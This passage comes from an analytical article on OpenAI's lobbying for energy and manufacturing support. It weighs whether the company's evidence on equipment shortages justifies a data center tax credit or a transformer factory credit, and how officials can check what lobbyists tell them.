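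Companies reply that lobbying tells officials about real problems they might otherwise miss. Lehane warned that data center developers often had to wait more than two years for critical equipment, and cited the delays to the Cardinal Hickory transmission line. Equipment makers' order books support the claim about wait times. A utility or legislator who has never planned a gigawatt data center may well need this kind of information.

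Leicht agrees that the bottlenecks are real and thinks critics were wrong to treat OpenAI's requests for manufacturing support and a wider tax credit as a disguised bailout. But Leicht objects when a company asks for help that protects its own position against competitors. By that test, speeding up the process for every power plant is easier to defend than guaranteeing one developer's debts.

The test is less useful for the data center tax credit, which would have been open to OpenAI's competitors too. In its letter, OpenAI says the country can't make enough transformers and other equipment. A credit for transformer factories would increase the supply, but a credit for data centers would add buyers competing for the same equipment. OpenAI's evidence therefore supports the factory credit much better than the data center credit.

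Officials can check some of what lobbyists tell them by asking utilities how long a grid connection takes or manufacturers when they can deliver a turbine. It is harder to check OpenAI's claim that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic growth over three years, because the figure comes from the company's internal analysis. It is harder still to know whether a company would cancel a project if it lost a tax break, since the company knows its plans best but benefits from saying it would cancel.
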